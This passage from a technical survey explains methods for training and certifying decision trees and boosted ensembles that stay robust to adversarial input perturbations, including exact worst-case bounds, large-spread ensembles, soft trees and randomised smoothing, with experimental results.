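If the solver finishes, no tree of that depth has a higher worst-case accuracy on the training data than the one it returns. The proof of this global optimum does not require continuity, so it holds even though the loss jumps as the thresholds move. The guarantee does not cover new data, and the solver often takes too long to finish. Vos and Verwer could prove optimality for most datasets only up to a depth of two. They recommend the method for datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features.

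Most of the solvers can also stop early and return the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer gave each method 30 minutes per tree on eight datasets, with three attack budgets per dataset. The best version of ROCT started from GROOT's tree and averaged 73.5% accuracy under attack on test data. GROOT, TREANT and five other versions of ROCT averaged between 69.2% and 72.9%. TREANT did poorly partly because it often ran out of time and was then scored as a model that always predicts the same class.

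Greedy trees did better than the XOR example suggests. Where the solver could prove the optimum, GROOT's worst-case accuracy on the training data was usually within 5% of it. GROOT's lowest result was about 87% of the optimal accuracy.

### How robust any model could be

Vos and Verwer also showed how to calculate an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy of any kind of model. If two examples have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same point, no model can be robust on both. The calculation pairs up as many such examples as possible, using each example at most once. Any model makes at least one error per pair under attack, so the number of pairs is a lower limit on its worst-case errors.

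If a model uses only the amounts, the ten payments form five such pairs, for example 38 with 52 and 48 with 62. No model can therefore exceed 50% worst-case accuracy, which is why every threshold on the amount was useless in the worst case. When the model also uses the account status, only payments with the same status can form a pair. The two honest payments from new accounts pair with two fraudulent ones, and the single fraudulent payment from an old account pairs with an honest one. These three pairs limit worst-case accuracy to 70%, so the account split is as robust as any model could be on these data.

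This limit affects how to read earlier comparisons. The GROOT experiments used a budget of 0.1 on every dataset, and all four methods scored about 77% on a dataset about blood donors. Vos and Verwer later calculated that, with that budget, no model can do better on this dataset than always predicting the more common class. On cylinder-bands, a dataset about printing faults, the same budget doesn't lower the limit. They therefore chose a separate budget for each dataset in the ROCT experiments, so that the attacks had an effect but robustness was still possible.

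### Training time

In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared the training time and robustness of tree ensembles on six datasets. They tuned every method for accuracy both with and without an attack, and allowed the training budget to differ from the attacker's. The table shows median results for a small radar dataset (Ionosphere) and a larger one on card fraud. Robust boosting is Andriushchenko and Hein's method, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble.

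| Method | Radar: accuracy under attack | Radar: training time | Fraud: accuracy under attack | Fraud: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 83% | 0.15 s | 10% | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 80% | 0.19 s | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Forest, four-case rule | 88% | 0.28 s | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, four-case rule | 80% | 0.29 s | 41% | 3.1 s |
| GROOT forest | 92% | 0.53 s | 76% | 2.5 s |
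| TREANT forest | 88% | 2,905 s | Ran out of time | – |
| Robust boosting | 90% | 36 s | 78% | 2,823 s |

Gerlach and colleagues conclude that forests built with GROOT or the four-case rule give the most robustness for their training time. TREANT took thousands of times longer and did not finish on any of the three larger datasets. Its forests were quicker to verify, but in most cases this didn't make up for the slow training.

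Results differed greatly between datasets. On data about German credit applicants, the ordinary forest scored 70% under attack and GROOT 69%. Gerlach and colleagues chose each budget so that attacks would succeed on about a tenth of the examples that an ordinary forest classified correctly, so it is odd that the tuned forest's accuracy on the fraud data fell from 77% to 10%. They also warn that a model can look robust by predicting the most common class most of the time.

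They could not explain why the four-case rule did so much worse in boosted trees than in forests. One possible cause is that when Chen and colleagues' algorithm scores a split in a new tree, it holds the earlier trees' predictions at their values for the unaltered example. A real attacker changes the input to every tree at once, so a change that does little harm in the new tree can do much more harm to the trees' combined prediction.

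## Minimising the worst-case loss of a boosted ensemble

To judge a new tree in a boosted ensemble, the trainer needs to know how much harm an attack can do to the existing trees. Andriushchenko and Hein calculate this harm exactly for trees with one split and bound it for deeper trees, then use the result to choose each new tree. Their method doesn't use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so jumps in the model's output don't prevent training.

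### The exact worst case for stumps

A decision stump is a tree with a single split. Let *F*(*x*) be the sum of *T* stumps, let each label *y* be +1 or −1, and call *yF*(*x*) the margin. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows. The worst input is therefore the allowed input with the lowest margin.

Each stump tests one feature, so the margin is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Under the box budget, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε whatever happens to the others. The lowest total is therefore the sum of the lowest values for each feature:

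$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{d}\;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{t\in S_k} y f_t(x_k+\delta_k)$$

where *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of stumps that test feature *k*. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds within reach, starts at the lowest allowed value and moves up, adding each stump's jump as it passes the threshold. The lowest running total is the minimum. Sorting takes the most time, so the whole calculation takes time of order *T* log *T*.

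If each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels has one reachable threshold, the algorithm examines 1,568 intervals instead of about 10^236 boxes. On the test set of cod-rna, the genetics dataset, the algorithm took 69 milliseconds, while a mixed-integer solver took 6.5 minutes.

### Choosing the next stump

When the trainer adds a stump on one feature, the worst-case contributions of all the other features stay fixed. The trainer only has to recalculate the chosen feature's worst case, taking its old stumps and the new one together. For a fixed threshold, the worst-case loss is still convex in the new leaf values, because the old stumps only add a different constant to the score for each possible attack, which doesn't affect convexity.

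A case with two stumps and two features shows why the existing worst case matters. The loss is exponential, *e*^(−*yF*), and ε is 0.1. The ensemble so far has one stump, which outputs −0.5 if *x*₁ is below 0.5 and +0.5 otherwise. There are six training points:

| *x*₂ | *x*₁ for points labelled −1 | *x*₁ for points labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55, 0.58 |

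The stump classifies all six correctly, but the attacker can push the four points near 0.5 across the threshold. The trainer now adds a stump on *x*₂ with threshold 0.5, which no point can cross. Call its left leaf value *u*. In the worst case, the two points labelled −1 on the left score 0.5 + *u*, and so does the point labelled +1. Their total loss is

$$2e^{\,0.5+u} + e^{-(0.5+u)}$$

which is lowest at *u* = −0.5 − ½ ln 2, or about −0.85. By symmetry, the right leaf value is +0.85.

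Chen and colleagues' algorithm fixes the old stump's predictions at their values for the unaltered points. If the trainer had done the same, the points near 0.5 would have looked safe already, and the best leaf values would have been only −0.35 and +0.35.

| New stump's leaf values | Total worst-case loss | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new stump | 7.81 | 100% | 33% |
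| −0.35 and +0.35 | 6.38 | 100% | 33% |
| −0.85 and +0.85 | 5.66 | 67% | 67% |

The robust update misclassifies two points that the old stump classified correctly, but it protects four others against perturbation. Each side of the new stump contains one point whose label differs from the rest, which keeps the leaf values finite. When every point on one side has the same label, the exponential loss keeps falling as the leaf value grows, so Andriushchenko and Hein cap leaf values at 1.

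Any threshold on *x*₂ above 0.3 and up to 0.7 would have given the same losses. For the first stump on a feature, the worst-case loss changes only when the threshold passes the edge of some training point's box, so it is enough to test two thresholds per point. The trainer solves the convex problem for each candidate and keeps the best. If several neighbouring thresholds tie, it takes the middle of the range, which here is 0.5.

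Later stumps on the same feature need a slightly longer list of candidate thresholds, which includes those already in use. A new stump can cancel an old one completely only if their thresholds coincide, because otherwise the attacker can use the gap between them. Andriushchenko and Hein's list may omit the thresholds already in use, so their update is the best among the listed candidates but not always the best possible.

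With *n* training points, one update takes time of order *n*²*T* log *T* per feature. The update cannot raise the exact worst-case loss on the training data, because a stump with both leaf values at zero leaves the ensemble unchanged. Since the loss also cannot go below zero, it converges.

The worst-case loss need not converge to the lowest value that stumps can reach, because adjusting only some of a convex function's variables at a time can stall at a kink. For example, |*a* − *b*| + 0.1(*a*² + *b*²) equals 0.2 at *a* = *b* = 1, and changing either variable alone raises it, although the minimum is 0 at *a* = *b* = 0. A trainer could instead keep the thresholds fixed and adjust all the leaf values together. The worst-case loss is jointly convex in the leaf values, and the exact attack supplies a subgradient in *T* log *T* time, so the subgradient method would approach the best leaf values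 for those thresholds.

### Deeper trees: a separate attack on each tree

The margin of deeper trees doesn't split up by feature, because a leaf two questions down can depend on two features together. Exact search is then too slow for training, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the simple per-tree bound described earlier, which adds up the most harmful reachable leaf of each tree. In effect, the attacker may choose a different changed input for each tree:

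$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y f_t(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{\delta} y f_t(x+\delta)$$

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which no single attack can fool every vulnerable tree. Three trees each vote +1 or −1 after testing the same feature, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. All three correctly vote +1 on an input of 11, which the attacker can change by up to 2. Lowering the input to 10 flips one tree's vote and raising it above 12 flips another's, but no single change flips both, and the threshold of 17 is out of range. The true worst total is therefore +1, while the per-tree bound is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which wrongly suggests that an attack exists. The exponential loss is 0.37 in the true worst case and 2.72 under the bound.

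The bound's error can grow with the number of trees. With 50 copies of each of the two vulnerable trees, the attacker can lower their combined vote from 100 only to 0, but the bound is −100.

To grow a tree, the trainer starts from each example's bound under the existing trees and chooses every split to minimise the bound on the new total loss. For a fixed threshold, this minimisation is again a convex problem in two leaf values. With *n* training examples, the method takes time of order *n*², while XGBoost takes time of order *n* log *n*.

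As in other greedily grown trees, a later split can still raise the total worst-case loss. TREANT prevents this with constraints, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein prune the finished tree from the leaves upwards, judging each removal by its effect on the bound for the whole tree. Even if pruning leaves only the root split, the bound cannot get worse, because the root is the best single split.

Boosting usually adds only a fraction α of each new tree, and convexity shows that this is safe too. If the bound is *B*(0) without the new tree and *B*(1) with all of it, then

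$$B(\alpha) \;\le\; \alpha B(1) + (1-\alpha)B(0)$$

so whenever the full tree lowers the bound, any fraction of it does as well.

The bound on the training loss therefore never rises from one round to the next. The true worst-case loss always lies below the bound, but it can rise in a particular round if the gap between the two narrows. The final ensemble may not be the most robust one of its size, because the splits are greedy and old thresholds stay in place. The guarantee also does not extend to new data.

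### How fast the training error can fall

*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) used the same per-tree bound to prove a rate of convergence for AdaBoost, an older boosting method in which each tree votes +1 or −1 with a weight α. Each training example also has a weight, initially 1. After each round, the algorithm multiplies this weight by *e*^α if the attacker can fool the new tree on that example, and by *e*^(−α) if not.

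Suppose the attacker can fool the new tree on a fraction *q* of the total weight. The best choice of α then multiplies the total weight by 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is less than 1 whenever *q* is below one half. Any example on which the attacker can fool the whole ensemble has a weight of at least 1, because its worst-case margin is zero or negative. The share of such examples therefore cannot exceed the average weight:

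$$\text{worst-case training error} \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{q_t(1-q_t)}$$

If *q* is 0.4 in every round, the average weight falls by about 2% per round. With 1,000 training examples, the average drops below 1/1,000 after 339 rounds, and from then on the attacker cannot fool the ensemble on any of them. The proof does not require continuity in the input.

The method needs each tree to do better than chance *under attack* on the current weights. On the ten points that made retraining cycle, the first stump tests the feature that the attacker cannot flip, and its *q* is 0.2. After reweighting, its two mistakes make up half of the total weight. Every available stump then has a *q* of at least one half, so the method stops with 20% of the points still misclassified.

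Guo and colleagues also build single trees with a guarantee. For each training example, the algorithm counts the wrong leaves that the attacker can reach anywhere in the tree. It makes a split only if that reduces the number of examples that the attacker can move to a wrong leaf. This takes O(*n* log *n*) time and needs no pruning. Across 18 datasets, the trees averaged 78.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.0% for single trees built with Andriushchenko and Hein's method and 72.3% for GROOT.

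Neither GROOT nor the trees of Chen and colleagues have a comparable guarantee. Guo and colleagues prove that optimising the worst-case Gini score amounts to minimising a *lower* bound on the tree's worst-case squared loss. The true loss can be higher than that bound, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low.

### Robustness in experiments

The robust test error is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong. Andriushchenko and Hein measured it exactly for boosted trees of depth four.

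| Dataset and budget ε | Ordinary boosting | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' trees | Minimising the bound | The bound itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 37.6% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 89.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Speed-limit signs (30 and 70), 8/255 | 31.4% | 26.7% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 21.4% |

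The bound is much tighter here than in the three-tree example. It can be loose on ordinary models, as on cod-rna, where it was 47.1%, almost ten percentage points above the exact error. Training against the bound favours trees for which it is low, and the true error cannot exceed it. On the handwritten digits, the robust model also placed almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, in the gap between black and white pixels.

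The digit results also help explain why Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model became easier to fool with small changes to many pixels. When Andriushchenko and Hein ran a similar training loop with small changes to every pixel, the robust test error fell from 89.6% to 15.1%, so much of the earlier failure probably came from training against large changes to a few pixels. But the model from this loop still had about four times the error of the model trained on the bound, and many of its thresholds remained close to 0 and 1. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that boosting cannot repair the fragile trees it builds early on.

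For stumps, minimising the exact worst-case loss had little advantage over minimising the bound. On the same digits, robust test error was 9.2% with the exact loss and 9.1% with the bound, compared with 99.9% for ordinary stumps. Training on the bound was about four times faster on average.

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained deeper ensembles on full ten-class image datasets, mainly to compare them with neural networks. The results are from 2019. The last column shows the lowest proven upper limit on robust test error among the networks in their comparison.

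| Dataset | ε | Test error | Robust test error | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.2% | 23.2% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 68.0% |

On MNIST, the fast bound gave 15.8% in 4.6 seconds, while computing the exact figure of 12.5% took 5.5 days. The CIFAR-10 model performs poorly even without an attack, because trees that test individual pixels cannot recognise an object that has moved slightly.

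More recent comparisons use tabular data. In Gerlach and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Andriushchenko and Hein's method had or tied for the highest accuracy under attack on four of six datasets. Training was slow, but the resulting ensembles were often quicker to verify than forests, by up to a factor of ten.

### A smooth substitute for the maximum

In their 2019 paper on boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues list the possible attacks instead of bounding them. The thresholds come from the training data, so the trainer knows every possible cell before growing the first tree and can list one representative input from each cell within the attacker's reach.

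The maximum over these representatives has kinks wherever two of them tie. Calzavara and colleagues replace it with the LogSumExp function, which is differentiable in the model's predictions:

$$\max_{j} \ell_j \;\approx\; \log\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\ell_j}$$

Here ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> is the loss on representative *j*. If the largest loss is *M*, the sum is at least *e*^*M* and at most *ke*^*M*, so LogSumExp is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most log *k*. This makes the loss suitable for ordinary gradient boosting, but it does not smooth the model's response to the input, a problem the list of representatives handles.

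The slope of LogSumExp is a weighted average of the slopes of the individual losses, with weights proportional to *e*^ℓ. If there are two representatives, with losses of 1.313 and 0.313, training puts 73% of the weight on the worse one. With many representatives, however, the worst one can receive only a small share of the weight.

The loan applicant has three options for working hours, six for capital gains, three for education level, and at most two each for occupation, marital status and work class. If the budget covers all these changes, there are up to 432 combinations, so the approximation error can reach log 432, or about 6.1. If one combination has a loss of 1.313 and the other 431 have a loss of 0.313, the worst one gets only 0.6% of the weight. Harmful combinations get a larger total share of the weight when many of them reach a harmful cell.

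A common remedy is to multiply the losses by a constant *c* inside the exponential and divide the logarithm by *c*, which reduces the maximum error to (log *k*)/*c*. With *c* = 10, the worst combination would get 98% of the weight. Calzavara and colleagues' formula has no such constant.

The experiment tested the method on census data from about 48,000 people, with the model predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only people below that income had a reason to cheat. The experiment measured precision (the share of "high income" predictions that are correct), recall (the share of high earners the model finds) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

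| Method | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Precision under attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.635 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.631 | 0.626 | 0.822 | 0.505 |
| LogSumExp training | 0.710 | 0.658 | 0.653 | 0.663 |

LogSumExp training had the best F1 under attack, but more than half of its lead over ordinary boosting was present without an attack. Attacks lowered its F1 by 0.052, compared with 0.063 for ordinary boosting, so the gain in resistance was small. Adversarial boosting barely lost F1 under attack, because it was trained on so many attacked low earners that it predicted "low income" too often and missed half of the high earners.

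### Ensembles that are easy to check

The per-tree bound is loose when no single change to the input can exploit the weaknesses of all the trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) prevent this by restricting where trees can split. An ensemble is *large-spread* if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. In the three-tree example, the attacker can change the input by up to 2, so the thresholds must be more than 4 apart. Thresholds of 12 and 17 meet this condition, but 10 and 12 don't.

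An attacker can move a feature anywhere within a range of width 2ε, so in a large-spread ensemble each feature can affect the result of at most one tree. Successful attacks on different trees therefore change different features. The box budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can combine these attacks and reach the worst leaf of every tree at once. This makes the per-tree bound exact, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

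Other budgets are harder because changes to different features add up. In a forest that decides by majority vote, every fooled tree counts equally, so the attacker only has to sort the trees by the size of the change needed to fool each one and start with the smallest. In a boosted ensemble, the attacker must also weigh how much each tree contributes to the score, since the trees that contribute most may need larger changes. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, prove that choosing which trees to attack is then NP-hard.

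Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Each number gets its own feature and its own stump, which outputs the number if the feature exceeds it and 0 otherwise. All features start at 0.25, and the attacker can change them by at most 11 in total to bring the score to at least 11. Moving two features past the thresholds 3 and 8 takes a total change of just over 10.5 and gives a score of exactly 11. Moving them past 5 and 8 would give 13 but takes a change of more than 12.5. Starting at 0.25 instead of 0 reduces the change needed by less than 1 in total, so an attack succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 11.

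This construction needs only stumps, so the fast exact method for stumps also depends on the box budget. Calzavara and colleagues give an exact algorithm for attackers who may change only a few features. It goes through the trees one by one, recording the greatest harm possible for each number of changed features, and is fast as long as that number is small.

To train a large-spread forest, the 2023 method grows an ordinary forest, selects trees whose thresholds conflict as little as possible, and shifts the remaining conflicting thresholds apart at random. The 2024 method modifies the boosting library LightGBM so that once a tree has split a feature at a threshold, later trees cannot split that feature within 2ε of it.

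The boosted version lost no accuracy under the box budget. The table compares it with ordinary boosted trees, whose robustness the researchers could give only as a range because the verification tool often ran out of time.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy of both | Ordinary trees under attack | Large-spread trees under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.03 | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
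| Webspam | 0.0008 | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

Checking 500 clothing images took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the handwritten digits, both took 3 seconds. The earlier forest method sometimes reduced accuracy considerably. On a malware dataset with ε = 0.015, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 88% but raised accuracy under attack from 78% to 88%.

These budgets are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.03, up to 17 trees can split on the same pixel. With ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, only two trees can, so a large ensemble would soon run out of useful splits.

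Large-spread training makes an ensemble's robustness easy to verify but doesn't directly optimise for it. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining this method with robust training. Andriushchenko and Hein's bound would then equal the exact worst-case loss for deep trees too, and each round of boosting would lower that loss or leave it unchanged.

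## Replacing the step function with a continuous model

The methods so far keep the tree's jumps, which leave no useful gradients, and so work without gradients. Another approach replaces the jumps with gradual changes, either in the model itself or only in the gradient calculations. This makes gradient-based attacks and training possible again, but their results may not hold for the original tree.

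### Soft trees

An ordinary split sends an input either left or right. A soft split sends it both ways, with weights that add up to 1 and depend on how far the input lies from the threshold. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average of all its leaf values. With a sigmoid as the weight, a one-split tree that jumps from −1 to +1 at a threshold *b* becomes

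$$f_\tau(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x-b)/\tau}} - 1$$

The width τ, often called the temperature, controls how gradual the change is. The output now has a slope with respect to both the input and the threshold, so gradient descent can adjust the thresholds. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) uses the slope with respect to the input to train a feature transformation together with the trees, which is difficult with hard splits.

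The output is steepest at the threshold, where its slope is 1/(2τ), so its Lipschitz constant is 1/(2τ). The slope changes fastest about 1.3τ to either side of the threshold, at a rate of about 0.19/τ², which is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

| Width τ | Lipschitz constant of the output | Lipschitz constant of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,925 |
| Hard split | None | None |

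Making the split ten times narrower therefore makes the convergence guarantees much weaker. A grid search needs ten times as many points per feature to guarantee the same accuracy. In Sinha and colleagues' theorem, the number of steps grows in proportion to the smoothness constant, so training needs about a hundred times as many steps.

The penalty on the attacker also has to grow a hundredfold when τ falls from 0.05, the value used for the earlier sigmoid unit, to 0.005. Under the penalty required at τ = 0.05, the attacker could still move the point at 0.45 across the threshold. The theorem still holds at τ = 0.005, but it then describes what is effectively ordinary training, because the attacker moves that point by less than a millionth.

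A narrow sigmoid is also almost flat except near its threshold. At an input of 0.45, with the threshold at 0.5, the slope of the output is 4.7 for τ = 0.1, 1.3 for τ = 0.01 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for τ = 0.001. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) notes that this flatness causes numerical problems in gradient training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a rescaled softsign curve, whose slope falls with the square of the distance from the threshold rather than exponentially. Ten widths from the threshold, the softsign is about 90 times as steep as the sigmoid.

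### Hardening the splits after training

Many users want an ordinary tree after training because its yes-or-no rules are fast to evaluate and easy to read. The bridge-maintenance study trains soft trees at a low temperature, such as 0.01, and then "freezes" them by replacing each sigmoid with a hard split that has the same weights and threshold.

Freezing the one-split tree changes its output by 2/(1 + *e*^(*d*/τ)) at a distance *d* from the threshold. At *d* = 5τ, the change is only 0.013, but it approaches 1 near the threshold, however small τ is. Lowering τ therefore shrinks the region where the two trees disagree without reducing the maximum disagreement, and an attacker can choose inputs from that region.

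If a point with label −1 lies at 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the point to 0.51. With τ = 0.1, the soft tree outputs 0.05 there, and its worst-case loss is 0.718. Hardening the tree raises that output to 1 and the worst-case loss to 1.313. With a budget of 0.04, the attacker cannot cross the threshold, and hardening lowers the worst-case loss from 0.668 to 0.313. A robustness result for the soft tree is therefore little evidence about the hard one, and the trainer has to measure the worst-case loss again after hardening, for instance by exact search.

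Keeping the tree soft avoids this problem but makes predictions slower. A hard tree of depth 10 evaluates ten splits per input, while a soft one evaluates all 1,023. In *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) address this with analog memory chips that evaluate all paths at once. The chips' cells respond gradually to their input, much like a sigmoid.

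In simulations on MNIST, random variation of 10% in the device thresholds lowered a soft tree's accuracy by 0.6% and a hard tree's by 45.3%. An adversarial attack on the root split lowered the soft tree's accuracy by 1.7% and the hard tree's by 14.4%. These results suggest that soft splits help, but random variation is much milder than a worst-case attack, and an attacker doesn't have to target the root.

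### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing keeps the hard tree. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the tree, and returns the most common class.

For a single step that rises from 0 to 1 at *b*, let the noise *z* have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average output is the probability that *x* + *z* is at least *b*:

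$$g(x) = \Pr(x+z \ge b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its slope is the normal density divided by σ, which is highest at *x* = *b*. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. (Similarly, a soft split is a hard split averaged over noise with a logistic distribution. In a whole soft tree, however, each split has its own independent noise, whereas randomised smoothing gives all the splits the same noisy input.)

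The same constant bounds the slope for any classifier with any number of features. Let *F* be 1 where the tree predicts a given class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the averaged output in a direction *u* of length 1 is the average of *F*(*x* + *z*)(*u*·*z*)/σ². This is largest when *F* is 1 exactly where *u*·*z* is positive. The positive part of *u*·*z* averages σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives the same bound, 1/(σ√(2π)). Adding trees or jumps therefore can't make the average steeper than a single step does.

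Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn this idea into a guarantee. If the most likely class has probability *p<sub>A</sub>* under the noise and the runner-up has probability *p<sub>B</sub>*, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in straight-line distance can alter the averaged prediction. With two classes, this simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p<sub>A</sub>*). They prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The theorem doesn't assume anything about the continuity of the original classifier, so it covers trees.

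The certificate is exact on the one-split tree. The point at 0.45 is 0.05 from the threshold. With σ = 0.1, the tree labels a noisy copy of the point correctly with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69, so *R* is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

### Why the certificate excludes the original tree

The two-split tree used earlier outputs +1 only from 0.505 to 0.515. With the same noise, a copy of the point at 0.45 lands in that interval 3.3% of the time. The correct class therefore has a probability of 96.7%, which gives the smoothed model a certified radius of 0.183, although a change of 0.055 fools the original tree.

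Both statements are true because averaging removes the narrow cell. Even an input in the middle of the cell has only a 4% chance of staying there after noise is added, so the averaged model predicts −1 everywhere. A user has to deploy the averaged model to benefit from the certificate. Averaging also removes narrow cells that represent real patterns, which can lower accuracy.

The guarantee is weaker when the budget limits the change to each pixel separately. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a Euclidean (L2) radius of 0.8 covers changes of at most 0.8/√784, or about 0.029, to every pixel at once, while the usual per-pixel (L∞) budget is 0.3.

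For most models, nobody can calculate *p<sub>A</sub>* exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples, typically 100,000 per input. Even if every sample gets the same class, the estimate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, only that *p<sub>A</sub>* is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

### Exact smoothing for stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids sampling by calculating the probability directly. This is possible because each stump tests only one feature, which also makes stumps easy to attack exactly. The method groups the stumps by feature. Since the noise in different features is independent, the groups' outputs are too, and the algorithm can add them one group at a time.

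Suppose three stumps test different features, and under the noise they vote correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. For the first two stumps, the chances of zero, one and two correct votes are 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. Adding the third makes the chances of zero, one, two and three correct votes 0.006, 0.092, 0.398 and 0.504. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.398 + 0.504 = 0.902, which gives a certified radius of 1.29σ.

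The number of possible sums could grow exponentially with the number of stumps. Horváth and colleagues therefore round the leaf values to a grid, typically with 100 levels, so that many combinations give the same sum. The calculation is exact for the rounded model. It took 1.2 seconds in total for about 2,000 digits and more than 500 stumps.

The stumps have to stay accurate under the noise. On breast-cancer data with σ = 1, an ensemble trained on clean data was only 26.3% accurate after smoothing. Horváth and colleagues instead let each training example count partly on both sides of a split. For example, with a threshold of 50 euros and a standard deviation of 10, a payment of 48 euros counts 58% on the left and 42% on the right. Ensembles trained this way were 100% accurate after smoothing. Training on randomly perturbed copies gave almost the same accuracy but certified 75.2% of examples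 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 86.1% for the exact weights.

The table compares their boosted ensembles with the best earlier method for certifying stumps. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius.

| Dataset | Straight-line radius | Certified accuracy, earlier method | Certified accuracy, smoothed stumps | Accuracy without attack, smoothed stumps |
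|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 60.6% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.4 | 51.5% | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.8 | 63.4% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 96.3% |

Smoothing cost little accuracy on most of these datasets. The exception is the shoe pictures, where ordinary training reached 95.0%.

The type of noise determines which budget the guarantee covers. Uniform noise between −λ and λ turns a step into a straight ramp with slope 1/(2λ), and certifies a radius of 2λ(*p<sub>A</sub>* − ½) for the sum of the absolute changes. Categories such as occupation have no natural scale for noise, so Horváth and colleagues calculate the worst effect of changing a few of them and combine it with the certificate for the numerical features. On census data, the smoothed model's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 77.5%.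 Its certified accuracy was 61.7% with one category changed and a numerical radius of 0.25.

The exact method doesn't extend to ensembles of deeper trees. Two such trees can test the same features in different combinations, so their outputs are no longer independent and the algorithm can't simply add them. Sampling still works for these ensembles, with its usual compute requirements and limit on the radius.

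### Attacking a differentiable stand-in

An attacker can also leave the tree unchanged, compute an attack on a differentiable stand-in, and try the resulting input on the real tree. An input that fools the real tree is an adversarial example however crude the stand-in, but the tree may still be vulnerable if the attack fails.

An attacker who knows the tree ensemble can use a smoothed version of it as the stand-in. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace every split of a trained ensemble with a sigmoid and follow the gradient. The temperature, which sets the sigmoids' width, can be too low or too high. At 0.001, the sigmoids were so steep that the gradient almost vanished, and the attack usually did worse than at 0.1. At 1, many examples that fooled the smoothed credit-risk model did not fool the original.

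In these tests, each feature could move by up to 20 percentile points of its distribution in the training data. On breast-cancer data, the gradient attack lowered a boosted model's accuracy from 96.0% to 7.6%, while random changes lowered it only to 84.5%. On German credit data, the gradient attack lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 42.3%, but GenAttack, a genetic search that needs no gradients, lowered it to 25.4%. Adding random noise to one feature at a time helped the gradient attack get past flat regions and lowered accuracy to 36.3%. The gradient attack's main advantage was speed, since it ran more than 100 times faster than GenAttack on random forests.

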